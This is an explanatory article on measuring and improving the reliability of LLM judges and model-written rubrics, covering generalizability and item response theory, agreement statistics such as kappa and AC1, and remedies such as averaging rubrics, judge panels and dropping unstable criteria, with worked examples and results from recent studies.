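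An evaluator learns little about a judge's quality from rerunning the judge alone. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a judge scored 20 responses twice and gave each the same score both times, for a reliability coefficient of 1.000.

The analysis uses generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. Kishore describes it as a way to examine how far a score would hold under other conditions that the researcher considers equally acceptable. The first step, a generalizability study (G-study), estimates the variance from each source. The second, a decision study (D-study), uses those estimates to predict the error of designs that nobody has run yet.

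### The calculation for one task

Here are invented scores out of 100 for four emails to the landlord, each judged twice under three rubrics.

| Email | Rubric 1 | Rubric 2 | Rubric 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 90 | 74, 78 | 74, 74 | 80 |
| B | 63, 67 | 75, 75 | 52, 58 | 65 |
| C | 65, 65 | 47, 51 | 51, 51 | 55 |
| D | 42, 46 | 40, 40 | 36, 36 | 40 |
| Average | 66 | 60 | 54 | 60 |

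Rubric 1 is lenient and rubric 3 is strict. There is also an interaction between rubric and email. Rubric 2's average equals the average of the whole table, so without an interaction email B would score its own average of 65 under that rubric. It scores 75, which is 10 points higher.

The G-study first calculates a mean square for each source. For judge noise, this means taking each judgment's distance from the average of its pair, squaring the distances and adding them up. The sum is 50. Dividing by 12, the number of pairs, gives 4.2. The other mean squares come from the averages in a similar way, but those averages also contain some variation from other sources, which has to be subtracted:

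| Source | Mean square | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1,700 | (1,700 − 82.7)/6 = 269.6 | 16.4 points |
| Rubric | 288 | (288 − 82.7)/8 = 25.7 | 5.1 points |
| Interaction | 82.7 | (82.7 − 4.2)/2 = 39.3 | 6.3 points |
| Judge noise | 4.2 | 4.2 | 2.0 points |

Each divisor is the number of judgments averaged: six for an email, eight for a rubric and two for one email under one rubric.

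For the D-study, suppose the evaluator wants at least 90% of the variance in scores to reflect real differences between emails. If only the ranking matters, m rubrics with one judgment under each give a share of

269.6 / (269.6 + 43.4/m)

where 43.4 is the interaction plus judge noise. One rubric gives 0.86 and two give 0.93, so two are enough. If there is a pass mark, the rubric variance counts as well and 43.4 becomes 69.1. Two rubrics then give 0.89 and three give 0.92, so the evaluator needs three.

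### Why one task isn't enough

The estimate of 5.1 points for the rubric is nearly useless by itself because it comes from only three rubrics. Under the usual assumption of normally distributed effects, a rough 95% interval runs from 0 to 38 points. If 30 tasks gave similar results, the interval would narrow to between 3.9 and 6.6 points.

To combine tasks, the evaluator averages each mean square over the tasks before subtracting. A variance can't be negative, but its estimate can be, by chance, when the true value is small. Setting any task's negative estimate to zero before averaging would make the result too high.

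If the same four systems answered every task, the evaluator can fit one model to all the scores. With `lmer`, a function in the free statistics language R that Messing and NCME both use, the formula is

`score ~ system + (1|task) + (1|task:rubric) + (1|system:task) + (1|system:task:rubric)`

The first term gives each system's average. The others are variances: how much the tasks differ in difficulty, how much rubrics for the same task differ in strictness, how much a system's answers vary from task to task, and how much a rubric favours one system's answer. The remaining variance is judge noise. The notation `task:rubric` means that each rubric belongs to one task, so rubric 1 for the email is unrelated to rubric 1 for a legal memo. NCME gives the comparable example of a school test in which each question belongs to one of four passages.

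### Total Evaluation Error

Messing used this approach in April 2026 to measure several other sources of variance, in a framework called Total Evaluation Error. In the safety test, three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) decided whether 141 replies from four AI models were safe. Each judge rated every reply eight times for each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. The 50,760 calls cost about $12.

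Disagreement between judges about particular replies was the largest source of variance, at 44%. Prompt wording accounted for less than 5%. Most replies were clearly safe, and the judges disagreed mainly about a few borderline ones, for example over whether a refusal was adequate.

The D-study compared 360 designs. Using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using all five wordings and eight repetitions as well would raise the cost to 120 times the original and cut the error by only another 3%. Doubling the number of replies was the most effective single change tested, reducing the variance by 38.7% and therefore the standard error by about 22%.

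The 44% share depends on the scale of the analysis and the choice of judges. When Messing analysed the same verdicts on a log-odds scale, which stretches differences between probabilities close to 0 or 1, the share rose to 87%, because 94% of the verdicts were "safe". In a separate check, the share was 60.6% for three newer leading models, compared with 23.8% for the original three. An evaluator should therefore report standard deviations in points as well as percentages of variance.

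### How often the usual interval is wrong

Messing also checked the usual confidence intervals, which come from one judge and one prompt and reflect only the spread of scores across items. Judges rated how conservative 150 AI-written texts were, from 1 to 5, under 45 combinations of judge, wording and temperature. A 95% interval from a single combination contained the average over all 45 only 49% of the time. On the safety task, the figure was 80%. Intervals that included the other sources of variance contained the average 93% of the time on both tasks.

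The 49% measures how poorly one set-up predicts the average over Messing's combinations, not how poorly it predicts a human rating.

An average over judges can also be meaningless. When the judges compared pairs of texts instead, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first text in 5% to 15% of cases, GPT-4o in 22% to 34% and Gemini in 55% to 71%. Messing left this version out of the comparison because the average, 34%, described none of the three judges well. When judges disagree this much, it makes sense to find out why.

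In a smaller test, nine people and the three judges decided which country each of 50 texts favoured. The judges' majority matched the human majority every time on the third of texts where the verdicts varied least between set-ups, but only 54.6% of the time on the third where they varied most. An evaluator can therefore use the measured variance to choose which answers a person should check.

### Adding the rubric's author

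Messing's study doesn't vary who or what writes the rubric. Claude Opus 4.6 reworded a single instruction to make the five versions, which all asked for the same thing. A new rubric can ask for different things, so the small share of variance from prompt wording isn't evidence that rubric variance is small. Messing considers the estimate a lower bound even for wording, since one model's paraphrases may be more alike than instructions written by different people.

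To measure the variance that rubrics add, the evaluator has the generator write several rubrics per task and includes the two rubric terms from the formula above. Comparing two generators requires several rubrics from each and another fixed term, like `system`, for the generator's name. With only one rubric from each, the evaluator couldn't distinguish a difference between the generators from ordinary variation among one generator's rubrics.

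The evaluator could also have a model paraphrase each rubric without changing its requirements. If scores differ little between paraphrases but a lot between rubrics, the variance comes from the choice of requirements. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* proposes a similar study of wording. In 200 simulated studies, each with 210 responses and three wordings, the estimated variances were correct on average.

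### What item response theory adds

The methods so far treat a score as a sum of effects, so a step from 2 to 3 counts the same as a step from 4 to 5. Item response theory, another method from educational testing, instead models the probability of each grade. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied it to seven judge models. They gave each judge four versions of its instructions: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. The probability that answer j gets a grade of at least k under version p is

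P(Yₚⱼ ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₚ(θⱼ − βₚₖ)))

Here θ is the quality of the answer, which is the same for all versions. The threshold β is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of getting at least grade k, and α is how sharply the judge separates answers on either side of that threshold. Suppose α is 2, the answer's quality is 1 and the threshold for a grade of 4 is 0.5. The answer has a 73% chance of getting at least a 4. If a new wording raises the threshold to 1, the chance falls to 50%. In this model, the drop reflects a stricter judge, since the answer's quality has not changed.

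Choi and colleagues calculate two measures from the fitted model:

- **Prompt consistency** starts from answers that received the same grade and measures how much their estimated quality varies. It then compares this figure between the four versions. A relative spread below 0.10 counts as acceptable.
- **Marginal reliability** is the share of variance in the estimated qualities that reflects differences between answers and not uncertainty in the estimates. It should be above 0.7.

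No judge passed both tests on every criterion. For summaries, GPT-4o passed on relevance, with a prompt consistency of 0.05 (lower is better) and a marginal reliability of 0.92, but failed on coherence because its prompt consistency was 0.29. All seven judges had low marginal reliability, between 0.34 and 0.53, when grading whether a chatbot's reply was understandable. This criterion had only two possible grades, which may have been too few to separate the replies.

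Prompt consistency would hardly change if a typo made a judge add one point to every grade, because the same answers would still be grouped together. An evaluator who cares about a pass mark should therefore check the thresholds as well.

The model also has no term for a rubric that favours one particular answer. Such interactions are a large part of rubric variance, so item response theory can supplement the repeat study but not replace it. It could be more useful for checking individual criteria, by treating each yes-or-no criterion as a test question with its own threshold and sharpness, but that would require many more than four answers per task.

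When judges rated images, marginal reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, but their scores had almost no correlation with human ratings.

### Does the overall verdict follow from the criteria?

Some judges score each criterion and then give an overall verdict of their own. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested whether the verdict follows from the criterion scores. They used Arena-Hard, with judges that compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before choosing an overall winner. They then fitted a regression:

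o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β₅f₅ + ε

Here o is the overall verdict, the f terms are the five criterion scores, and ε is the part of the verdict that the scores don't explain. A second version added squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combined them in a more complicated way. The table gives the share of variance in the verdicts that the better version left unexplained.

| Judge | Unexplained |
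|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60% to 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87% to 91% |

Feuer and colleagues interpret a high figure as a failure to follow the rubric. This is plausible for DeepSeek, but even a faithful judge's figure would be above zero, because the instructions told judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the type of question, while the regression applies the same weights to every question. If a judge weighs style heavily for a poem and hardly at all for code, the regression will count some of the resulting variation as unexplained.

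The scores for different criteria were also very similar, with rank correlations often above 0.93. The judges may have scored all five criteria from one general impression. But the correlations alone don't prove this, because systems that are better in one respect tend to be better in most others.

None of this was visible in the final ranking. After the benchmark converted the verdicts to Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses as in chess, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance. Averaging removes noise, so some increase in explained variance is normal, but such a close fit is not evidence that the judge followed the rubric.

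An evaluator who calculates the total from weighted verdicts can also ask the judge for a separate overall grade. If that grade often differs from the total, the rubric may be missing something that matters, or its weights may be wrong.

### When high agreement means little

Suppose two judges each grade 100 answers and each fails five. The table shows what happens as they fail more of the same answers.

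| Answers that both judges fail | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 92% | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 96% | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the judges agree on 90% of answers, but only because both pass them. They never fail the same answer. Kappa is low as a result, while AC1, an alternative that calculates chance agreement differently, stays high.

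In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters checked 100 altered moral dilemmas and agreed on 94 of them, but kappa was −0.02. One rater failed one dilemma and the other failed five. They disagreed on six, so they didn't fail any of the same ones.

A handful of cases can largely determine kappa. In the table, a single shared failure raises it from −0.05 to 0.16. Kappa can also be low when the disagreements are minor. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.11 for one quality rating, although the ratings matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point.

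For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa and reports raw agreement, AC1 and a measure called PABAK. With two possible verdicts, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it adds no information. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does better by reporting raw agreement next to kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. The most informative option is to report how many answers both judges passed, how many both failed, and how many each failed alone.

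It also helps to report agreement separately for criteria that only some answers meet, because the verdict makes the most difference there. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, disagreement between repeated verdicts on medical criteria was 5.4% overall and 9.5% on criteria that between 10% and 90% of answers met.

Whether agreement appears to rise or fall can depend on the coefficient used. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) had four AI systems look for a type of loan condition in company filings. When the researchers changed the rule for which documents counted, kappa rose for all six pairs of systems and AC1 fell for all six. A more elaborate statistical model was no better at detecting errors that all four systems shared. Because the model used only the systems' answers, it estimated the chance that a condition existed at below 0.01% when none of them found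 one.

### What to report

Messing's checklist for studies that use AI models as judges begins with the exact prompts, model versions, dates, temperatures and number of repetitions. When a model writes the rubrics, a reader also needs:

- the generator's instructions and settings, and the full text of every rubric
- the number of tasks, answers, rubrics per task and judgments per rubric
- the number of unusable rubrics and how the evaluator scored answers under them
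- the standard deviations for the rubric, the interaction and judge noise, in points
- the standard error, with a note on whether it applies to a score or to a difference between two scores
- the choices that the standard error treats as fixed, such as the generator and the judge
- the counts behind any agreement figure
- a separate comparison with human verdicts or another outside standard

An evaluator with only a few rubrics per task should widen the margin of error. Messing found that with about three versions of a factor, 95% intervals contained the target only 80% to 90% of the time. A parametric bootstrap, which simulates many new datasets from the estimated variances, corrected this.

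For email A in the worked example, an evaluator could report: "The score is 80 out of 100, averaged over three rubrics with two judgments per rubric. The standard error of 4.7 points accounts for variation among rubrics from the same generator and among judgments by the same judge. It doesn't account for a change of generator or judge, or for requirements that every rubric omits."

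## What reduces the variance, and what does each remedy leave untouched?

An evaluator who has measured the variance can choose a remedy that fits its source. Most remedies make a score more repeatable, but only a few can make it more accurate.

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze one rubric | Score changes caused by new rubrics | That rubric's errors, and judge noise |
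| Average over several rubrics | Differences between rubrics, and judge noise | Requirements the generator usually omits |
| Split the judgment into small criteria | Noise in the total | Badly chosen criteria |
| Repeat the verdicts | Judge noise | The judge's bias, and the rubric's errors |
| Use several judges | Differences in strictness between judges | Errors the judges share |
| Drop unstable criteria | Judge noise | Criteria that are stable but wrong |
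| Check a criterion with code | Judge noise on that criterion | Anything the code doesn't test |
| Have an expert edit the rubric | Omissions and invented requirements | Judge noise, and the expert's own mistakes |
| Calibrate against human scores | The judge's average bias | Disagreement about particular answers |

### Freezing one rubric

The easiest remedy is to generate one rubric and use it for every answer. All the answers are then held to the same requirements, so an evaluator can compare their scores.

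Errors in a rubric are easiest to fix before it is frozen. *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, froze its grading rubric in July. Any later change requires a new version and a fresh audit of the affected runs. An earlier version had a "blocked" verdict for agents stopped by something outside their control. Only three of the ten "blocked" verdicts checked were genuine, so the frozen version omits that verdict.

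A judge can still give different verdicts under a fixed rubric. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes RubricForge, a method that tests several rubrics on validation data and keeps the best one unchanged. The paper concludes that the same record of an agent's work will always get the same verdict. That is true only if the judge is deterministic, but GPT-5.4 changed 4.8% of its verdicts on software patches under fixed rubrics.

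Freezing the rubric also turns rubric variance into a fixed bias, which regrading doesn't reveal. In the worked example based on the study by Gerek and colleagues, grading again under a frozen rubric moves the score by only about 0.02, but the score still typically lies 0.081 from the average over all the rubrics the generator could have written. If the frozen rubric for the landlord email includes the criterion about legal duties, the email will lose those two points every time.

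An evaluator can avoid much of this bias by freezing five rubrics instead of one. The scores stay comparable over time, but each answer has to be judged five times.

A fixed list can also help different judges agree. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) had a model write five to eight criteria for each of thousands of unsolved biomedical questions. One criterion, for a question about Alzheimer's disease, required the answer to acknowledge that no therapy of the proposed type had yet entered a trial. The Spearman correlation between judges was 0.35 when they scored broad qualities and 0.82 when they used the fixed lists. Jeong attributes the increase to the lists being fixed, but the new criteria were also much more specific, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The correlations measure agreement between models, not agreement with medical experts.

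### Averaging, merging or choosing rubrics

An evaluator who has several rubrics for a task can use them in three ways.

**Averaging** means grading the answer under each rubric and taking the mean score. In the coding example, averaging over five rubrics more than halved the error.

**Merging** combines several drafts into one rubric before any grading. The prompt in *BoRP* (2026) gives a model three drafts and tells it to keep any feature that appears in more than one of them and to remove one-sided descriptions. If the drafts are independent and the model follows this rule exactly, the effect on a requirement depends on how often the generator includes it:

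| Chance that one draft includes the requirement | Chance that the merged rubric includes it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 97% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 20% | 10% |

Merged rubrics therefore differ less from one another than single drafts do. But a requirement that the generator usually omits becomes even rarer in merged rubrics, which is a serious drawback if experts consider it essential. Averaging the scores from separate drafts would keep some credit for it, because it would appear in about one draft in five.

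**Choosing** keeps one draft and discards the rest. Tkachenko and colleagues, for example, keep the draft that best separates strong answers from weak ones. A good test can select a better rubric, but the score still depends on a single draft, so differences between drafts don't average out. RubricForge has the same limit, although its validation data give the choice an outside standard.

No method can recover a requirement that every draft omits.

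### Splitting a judgment into small criteria

*Making LLM Graders Consistent*, a forum post, proposes having a model write a dozen or two criteria and using the same ones for every text. For a poem, they might include a strong first sentence and a conclusion that "lands". The judge scores the text on each criterion from 1 to 10, ideally in separate calls, and the evaluator averages the scores. The post argues that even somewhat arbitrary criteria will make the result more consistent.

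Suppose each criterion's score has a standard deviation of 1 point between runs. If the judge scores 16 criteria in separate calls and the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 0.25. If the judge scores all 16 in one call, a passing impression of the text may raise or lower all the scores together. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the standard deviation of the average falls only to 0.73.

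However, asking for one overall score 16 times and averaging the results would also give 0.25, for the same number of calls. Splitting is better only if narrow questions produce less noise than broad ones, or if one call can answer many narrow questions well. There is some evidence that narrow questions produce less noise. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute their judge's steady verdicts to criteria that each cover one point and need no outside context, though they didn't test looser wording. Choi and colleagues found that more detailed instructions tended to make a judge steadier when the prompt's wording changed.

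None of these remedies makes the score valid. An evaluator could grade emails to landlords about broken heating on whether they have a greeting, use complete sentences and end with a name. A judge would give almost the same scores every time, but an email that never mentioned the heating could get full marks. According to the post itself, the choice of criteria affects accuracy.

Arbitrary criteria can make a score look steadier without making it more useful. If an evaluator doubles the length of a rubric by adding equally weighted criteria that every email meets, the noise in the score halves. The gap between the scores of good and bad emails also halves, so the score separates them no better than before.

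*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás et al., 2026) tested splitting on 1,000 real chatbot conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. GPT-5.2 wrote about 13 yes-or-no criteria for each conversation, and three judges from different companies used them to score 16 models. The table compares this method with an overall score from 1 to 10. The middle column shows how many models received the same rank from both judges in the pair that agreed least.

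| Scoring method | Models with the same rank | Average gap between neighbouring models, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 7 of 16 | 2.24 |
| Yes-or-no criteria | 14 of 16 | 2.22 |
| Yes-or-no criteria after filtering | 16 of 16 | 3.26 |

The judges that gave one overall score had also read the list of criteria, so the improvement from 7 to 14 seems to come from judging each criterion separately, not from extra information. The judges that did this answered all the criteria for a conversation in one call, which kept the cost low. But the overall scores already produced very similar rankings, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.986, so separate judgments mostly stopped close neighbours in the ranking from swapping places.

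Filtering removed 35% of the criteria and widened the gaps between models by 47%. The removed criteria included those that every model passed or every model failed. Removing such criteria widens every gap, because the same differences make up a larger share of a shorter rubric. If all the removed criteria had been of this kind, the gaps would have grown by 54%. The noise grows in proportion, so the wider gaps don't show that the benchmark separates models better. The filters also used the same models and judges as the test, and one filter removed criteria that ran against the existing ranking, so a fair test of the perfect agreement would need new models.

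### Repeating the verdict

An evaluator can reduce judge noise by averaging several runs. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) requests eight scores in a single call and averages them to estimate the judge's expected score. If the scores are independent, averaging divides the standard deviation by √8, or about 2.8.

Averages and majority votes can give different scores. Suppose the judge accepts "before the weekend" as a definite date in 60% of runs. The email scores 1.0 in those runs and 0.7 in the others, so the average approaches 0.88 as the number of runs grows. A majority vote approaches 1.0 because most runs accept the phrase. The average shows that the judge's verdicts were split, while a majority vote suits decisions that need a yes or no. When the split is close, a reliable majority can take 11 runs or more.

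Changing the judge may be cheaper than repeating it. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, had three models grade the same 100 answers to finance and law questions four times each:

| Judge | Average standard deviation of an answer's score, out of 100 | Same total in all four runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.45 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.06 | 62% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 5.42 | 40% |

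On these averages, an evaluator would have to average about 14 runs of DeepSeek to match the precision of one run of GPT-6 Astra.

Greedy decoding makes a judge's scores more consistent at no extra cost, but it may reduce accuracy. Yin and colleagues found that their judge's agreement with experts was more than 15% lower with greedy decoding than with its high reasoning setting. Part of that gap may come from the difference in reasoning effort, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of turning off sampling.

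Repetition can also confirm that a measurement is weak. *When Rubrics Fail* examines how well HealthBench scores detect 13 types of medical error. AUROC was 0.594 the first time GPT-4.1 graded all 1,921 pairs of answers and 0.598 the second time. Individual results changed, but both times the scores detected errors only slightly better than chance.

### Judges that take turns

A panel of judges can correct for differences in strictness between them, which repeated scoring by one judge can't do. *CyclicJudge* measures those differences on the 80 two-turn questions in MT-Bench. Three models each answered every question ten times, and five judges scored every answer from 1 to 10. When Qwen 2.5 7B was the only judge, it ranked itself first, although the other judges' consensus ranked it last.

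In a conventional panel, every judge scores every answer. *CyclicJudge* instead has the judges take turns. The first judge scores the first answer, the second judge scores the second, and so on, returning to the first judge after the last. Each judge scores the same number of answers.

The proof that this is the best allocation compares three ways to spend B judge calls on each of n questions, with K judges. Let σ²_G be the variance between a model's repeated answers to the same question, σ²_J the variance in strictness between judges, and σ²_E the remaining noise. Apart from the variance due to the choice of questions, the variance of the model's average score is

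- if every judge scores each answer: (Kσ²_G + σ²_E)/(nB)
- if a random judge scores each answer: (σ²_G + σ²_J + σ²_E)/(nB)
- if the judges take turns: (σ²_G + σ²_E)/(nB)

The proof defines each judge's bias as its distance from the panel's average, so the biases add up to zero. If all K judges score every answer, the biases cancel exactly, but the same number of calls covers only 1/K as many answers. Random assignment covers more answers, but some judges grade more often than others by chance, so a little bias remains. Taking turns covers as many answers as random assignment and gives every judge an equal share, so the biases cancel exactly. The variance from taking turns can't be higher than that of either alternative.

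The table below gives the formulas' results for Qwen's average score, using the published variances and five calls per question. The last column adds the variance due to the choice of questions.

| Design | Standard deviation on these 80 questions | Standard deviation for similar questions in general |
|---|---|---|
| One judge scores five answers | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Five judges score one answer | 0.084 | 0.162 |
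| A random judge scores each of five answers | 0.082 | 0.161 |
| Five judges take turns on five answers | 0.066 | 0.153 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from using five judges rather than from how they are assigned. Having them take turns reduces the error by another 19% compared with random assignment on the same questions, but by only 5% for estimating how the model would do on similar questions.

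The biases cancel only in the average. Each answer's score still carries the bias of the one judge that gave it, so this method is unsuitable for deciding whether an answer passes or which of two answers is better. It also doesn't remove any bias the whole panel shares, such as a preference for long answers.

### When a panel does worse than one judge

Kohli's nine judges were worth only about two independent ones because they made many of the same mistakes. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) studies the same problem by measuring the angle between judges' scores and human scores, where a smaller angle means closer agreement. Going from one judge to five reduced the angle by 7.6 to 9.5 degrees. Where the judges shared a standard that differed from people's, adding more judges only brought their average closer to that standard.

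The study also identifies an unfair comparison that makes panels look better than people. Averaging improves human scores too, so the average score of a five-judge panel should not be compared with the agreement between two individual people. By that comparison, the panel beat the human benchmark on all three rubrics. When the panel and a single person were each compared with the same average of two other people's scores, the panel no longer led on the subjective rubrics.

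A weak judge can make a panel less accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch tested panels on 80 synthetic chatbot conversations with six criteria each. Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference labels 60.4% of the time, GPT-5.4-nano 51.0% and Llama 3.1 8B 19.4%. A majority vote of the three cost more than Gemini alone and matched less often (57.1%), although its total scores were slightly closer to the reference. Voting among repeated runs of one model also had mixed results. It raised Gemini's accuracy by at most 1.1 points, lowered GPT's by 2.0 to 4.1 and raised Llama's by 2.1 to 5.4. Each set-up ran only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

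Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found a similar limit when they used judges' scores to train a small model. Averaging the scores did no better than using the best single judge. Their method, RaRE, did better than any single judge on medical and science benchmarks. It gives more weight to confident judges and skips answers on which the judges strongly disagree. Skipping those answers is workable in training, but an evaluation that did so would no longer measure performance on the full set of tasks. An evaluator could send them to a person instead.

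### Dropping unstable criteria

An evaluator can remove criteria that a judge can't apply consistently. *Prosa* drops any criterion whose verdict changes across three runs on one model's answers. A useful criterion can fail this test because one answer is borderline.

RAR² uses a more careful test, which asks whether a criterion's verdicts differ between answers by more than judge noise would explain. For each criterion, the judge gives K verdicts on each of several answers. Let q be the probability that the judge passes a particular answer. The variance of a single verdict is then

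Var(q) + average of q(1 − q)

The first part reflects stable differences between answers, and the second is judge noise. If φ is the first part's share of the total, the reliability of an average of K verdicts is

ρ = Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ)

Suppose 16 emails each receive five verdicts on whether they give a date. If half of them always pass and half always fail, φ and ρ are both 1. Now suppose the criterion is whether the email "sounds professional", and each email has a 60% chance of passing on each run. Some will happen to get four passes and others two, which looks like a difference in quality, but φ and ρ are both 0.

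With so few verdicts, any estimate of φ is rough. Yin and colleagues therefore calculate the probability that ρ is at least 0.5, which for five verdicts means φ is at least 1/6. They drop a criterion if this probability is below 55%, but always keep the most heavily weighted criteria and those with too little evidence.

Qwen models trained with the method, using rubric scores as the reward, had higher average scores across five test sets than models trained on all the criteria. The gain was 3.1 points for a small model and 3.7 for a larger one. The table gives the small model's scores on HealthBench.

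| Criteria used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| All | 46.2 |
| Drop if the probability is below 40% | 46.7 |
| Drop if below 55% | 49.7 |
| Drop if below 70% | 44.6 |
| Drop the same share as at 55%, but at random | 43.1 |

The random removals show that the benefit comes from which criteria are dropped. It also depends heavily on the threshold. At 40% the method removed under 2% of the criteria and hardly helped, while at 70% it removed 26% and did harm. Five verdicts were enough, since using seven required 40% more judge calls and changed the scores by at most 0.54 points.

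The judge used in training also did the final scoring, so a blind comparison by human experts adds useful evidence. On 100 HealthBench questions, the experts preferred the small model trained with RAR² 72 times and the one trained on all criteria 9 times, with 19 ties. On finance and law questions, they preferred the RAR² model 79 to 18.

The improvement that Yin and colleagues report for RAR² is harder to interpret. Agreement between the training verdicts and experts rose from 72% to 96% on finance and law questions, and wrong passes and fails fell from 27.8% of decisions to 1.8%. The method dropped only about 15% of decisions, so even if all of those had been wrong, 12.7% of all decisions would still have been errors. Dropping decisions therefore can't explain the whole improvement. The experts could choose only "pass" or "fail" when they checked the original method, but could also choose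 "drop" when they checked RAR², so the two figures may not use the same standard.

Yin and colleagues restore the full rubric when they test the finished models, so their results support dropping criteria in training but not in evaluation. Dropping criteria can change what a rubric measures. In the Belgian geometry exam, the least consistent criteria concerned whether a student's proof was sufficient. Without them, the exam would be easier to grade but much less useful. In an evaluation, it is usually better to try rewriting an unstable criterion before dropping it.

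*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* proposes keeping every criterion but giving more weight to those estimated to best separate good answers from poor ones. The same estimates can be used to choose which criteria to judge when there isn't enough money to judge them all. A model trained with half the usual number of criteria had an average score across four datasets within 0.1 points of that of a model trained the ordinary way on full rubrics.

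### Code checks and expert editing

Some criteria don't need a model to judge them. A program can count the words in the landlord email and will give the same result every time at almost no cost. The rubric can still vary, because a new draft may ask for a different length or not mention length. In the safety tests by Loye and colleagues, programs checked nearly all of the criteria, but new rubrics still changed the scores.

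A program also tests only what its author thought to specify. Jeong had AI agents cite research papers and checked 4,863 citations. More than 99% led to a real paper, so a program that tested only the links would have passed nearly all of them. But a model judge rated 15.9% of the papers as not supporting the claim, and a judge from another model family rated 10.6% that way. One agent cited an eye study for a figure on vaccine efficacy. Checking the links with code and the content with a model would work well here.

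Software tests have similar limits. Gerek and colleagues cite an OpenAI audit of 138 coding tasks that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. The auditors found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks. They had chosen difficult tasks, so the rate for ordinary ones is probably lower.

Expert editing is one of the few remedies that can add a requirement the generator always misses. The edits can be small, since two human criteria per request made Gemini 3 Flash much more accurate on RubricBench. Gerek and colleagues describe an earlier project in which developers revised the rubric a model had written for each software bug before people and a model used it to judge patches.

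Editing a model's rubric takes expert time for every task, and the expert may accept a plausible draft without noticing what is missing. Having the expert list the essential requirements before seeing the draft can reduce that risk.

### Calibrating with examples

An evaluator can also show the judge some answers that people have already graded. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on students' answers to college chemistry questions. With no examples, Gemini 3 Flash matched the human graders on 639 of 819 verdicts, or 78.0%. With five examples, it matched them on 661, or 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong, so they changed the judge's standard more than the net gain of 22 suggests.

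Their tool balances the examples between "met" and "not met", to keep the judge from learning that one verdict is more common. The examples don't help every judge. In the test on chatbot conversations, removing them lowered accuracy by 0.6 points for Gemini and 2.7 for GPT-5.4-nano, but raised it by 2.1 for Llama.

Another approach adjusts the judge's scores afterwards. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) keeps the judge and the rubric fixed and uses human-scored answers to learn how to convert the judge's output into a final score. The same conversion is then applied to every new answer, but it may no longer be correct if the evaluator changes the judge or the rubric.

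### Precise scores with the wrong average

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested how much an evaluator gains from repeated grading. Twelve models graded 977 practice essays for Brazil's university entrance exam, and eleven of them also graded 1,400 English essays. Each model graded each of its essays at least three times. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

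The first measure was dependability, the share of variance in a judge's scores that reflects differences between essays rather than noise between runs. Nine of the twelve judges reached 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two. By this measure, repeated runs had little room to improve the scores.

But the judges differed widely in strictness. On the Brazilian exam's scale from 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. All twelve judges still correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation. On the English essays, two trained human graders differed in strictness by about 1% of the scale, while the gap between the strictest and most lenient models was 15% to 33%.

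The published variances show why more runs would hardly help. The noise between runs had a standard deviation of about 43 points on average. For a judge with that much noise and a bias of 189 points, the typical combined error is

√(189² + 43²) ≈ 194

A hundred runs would reduce the noise to about 4 points and the combined error to 189. Sunkavalli concludes that replication makes a biased estimate more precise without removing the bias.

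The human scores for the Brazilian essays are an imperfect standard because they came from websites where students submit practice work, with no information about the graders. But two of the judges differ by 219 points on the same essays, so at least one of them must be wrong whatever the human scores are.

After the main study, Sunkavalli tested several remedies. Scoring each of the exam's five competencies in a separate call roughly halved the halo effect, in which a judge's general impression of an essay influences all its scores. For the cheaper judges, the median correlation that the effect added between scores fell from 0.31 to 0.16. However, this remedy required five calls per essay instead of one.

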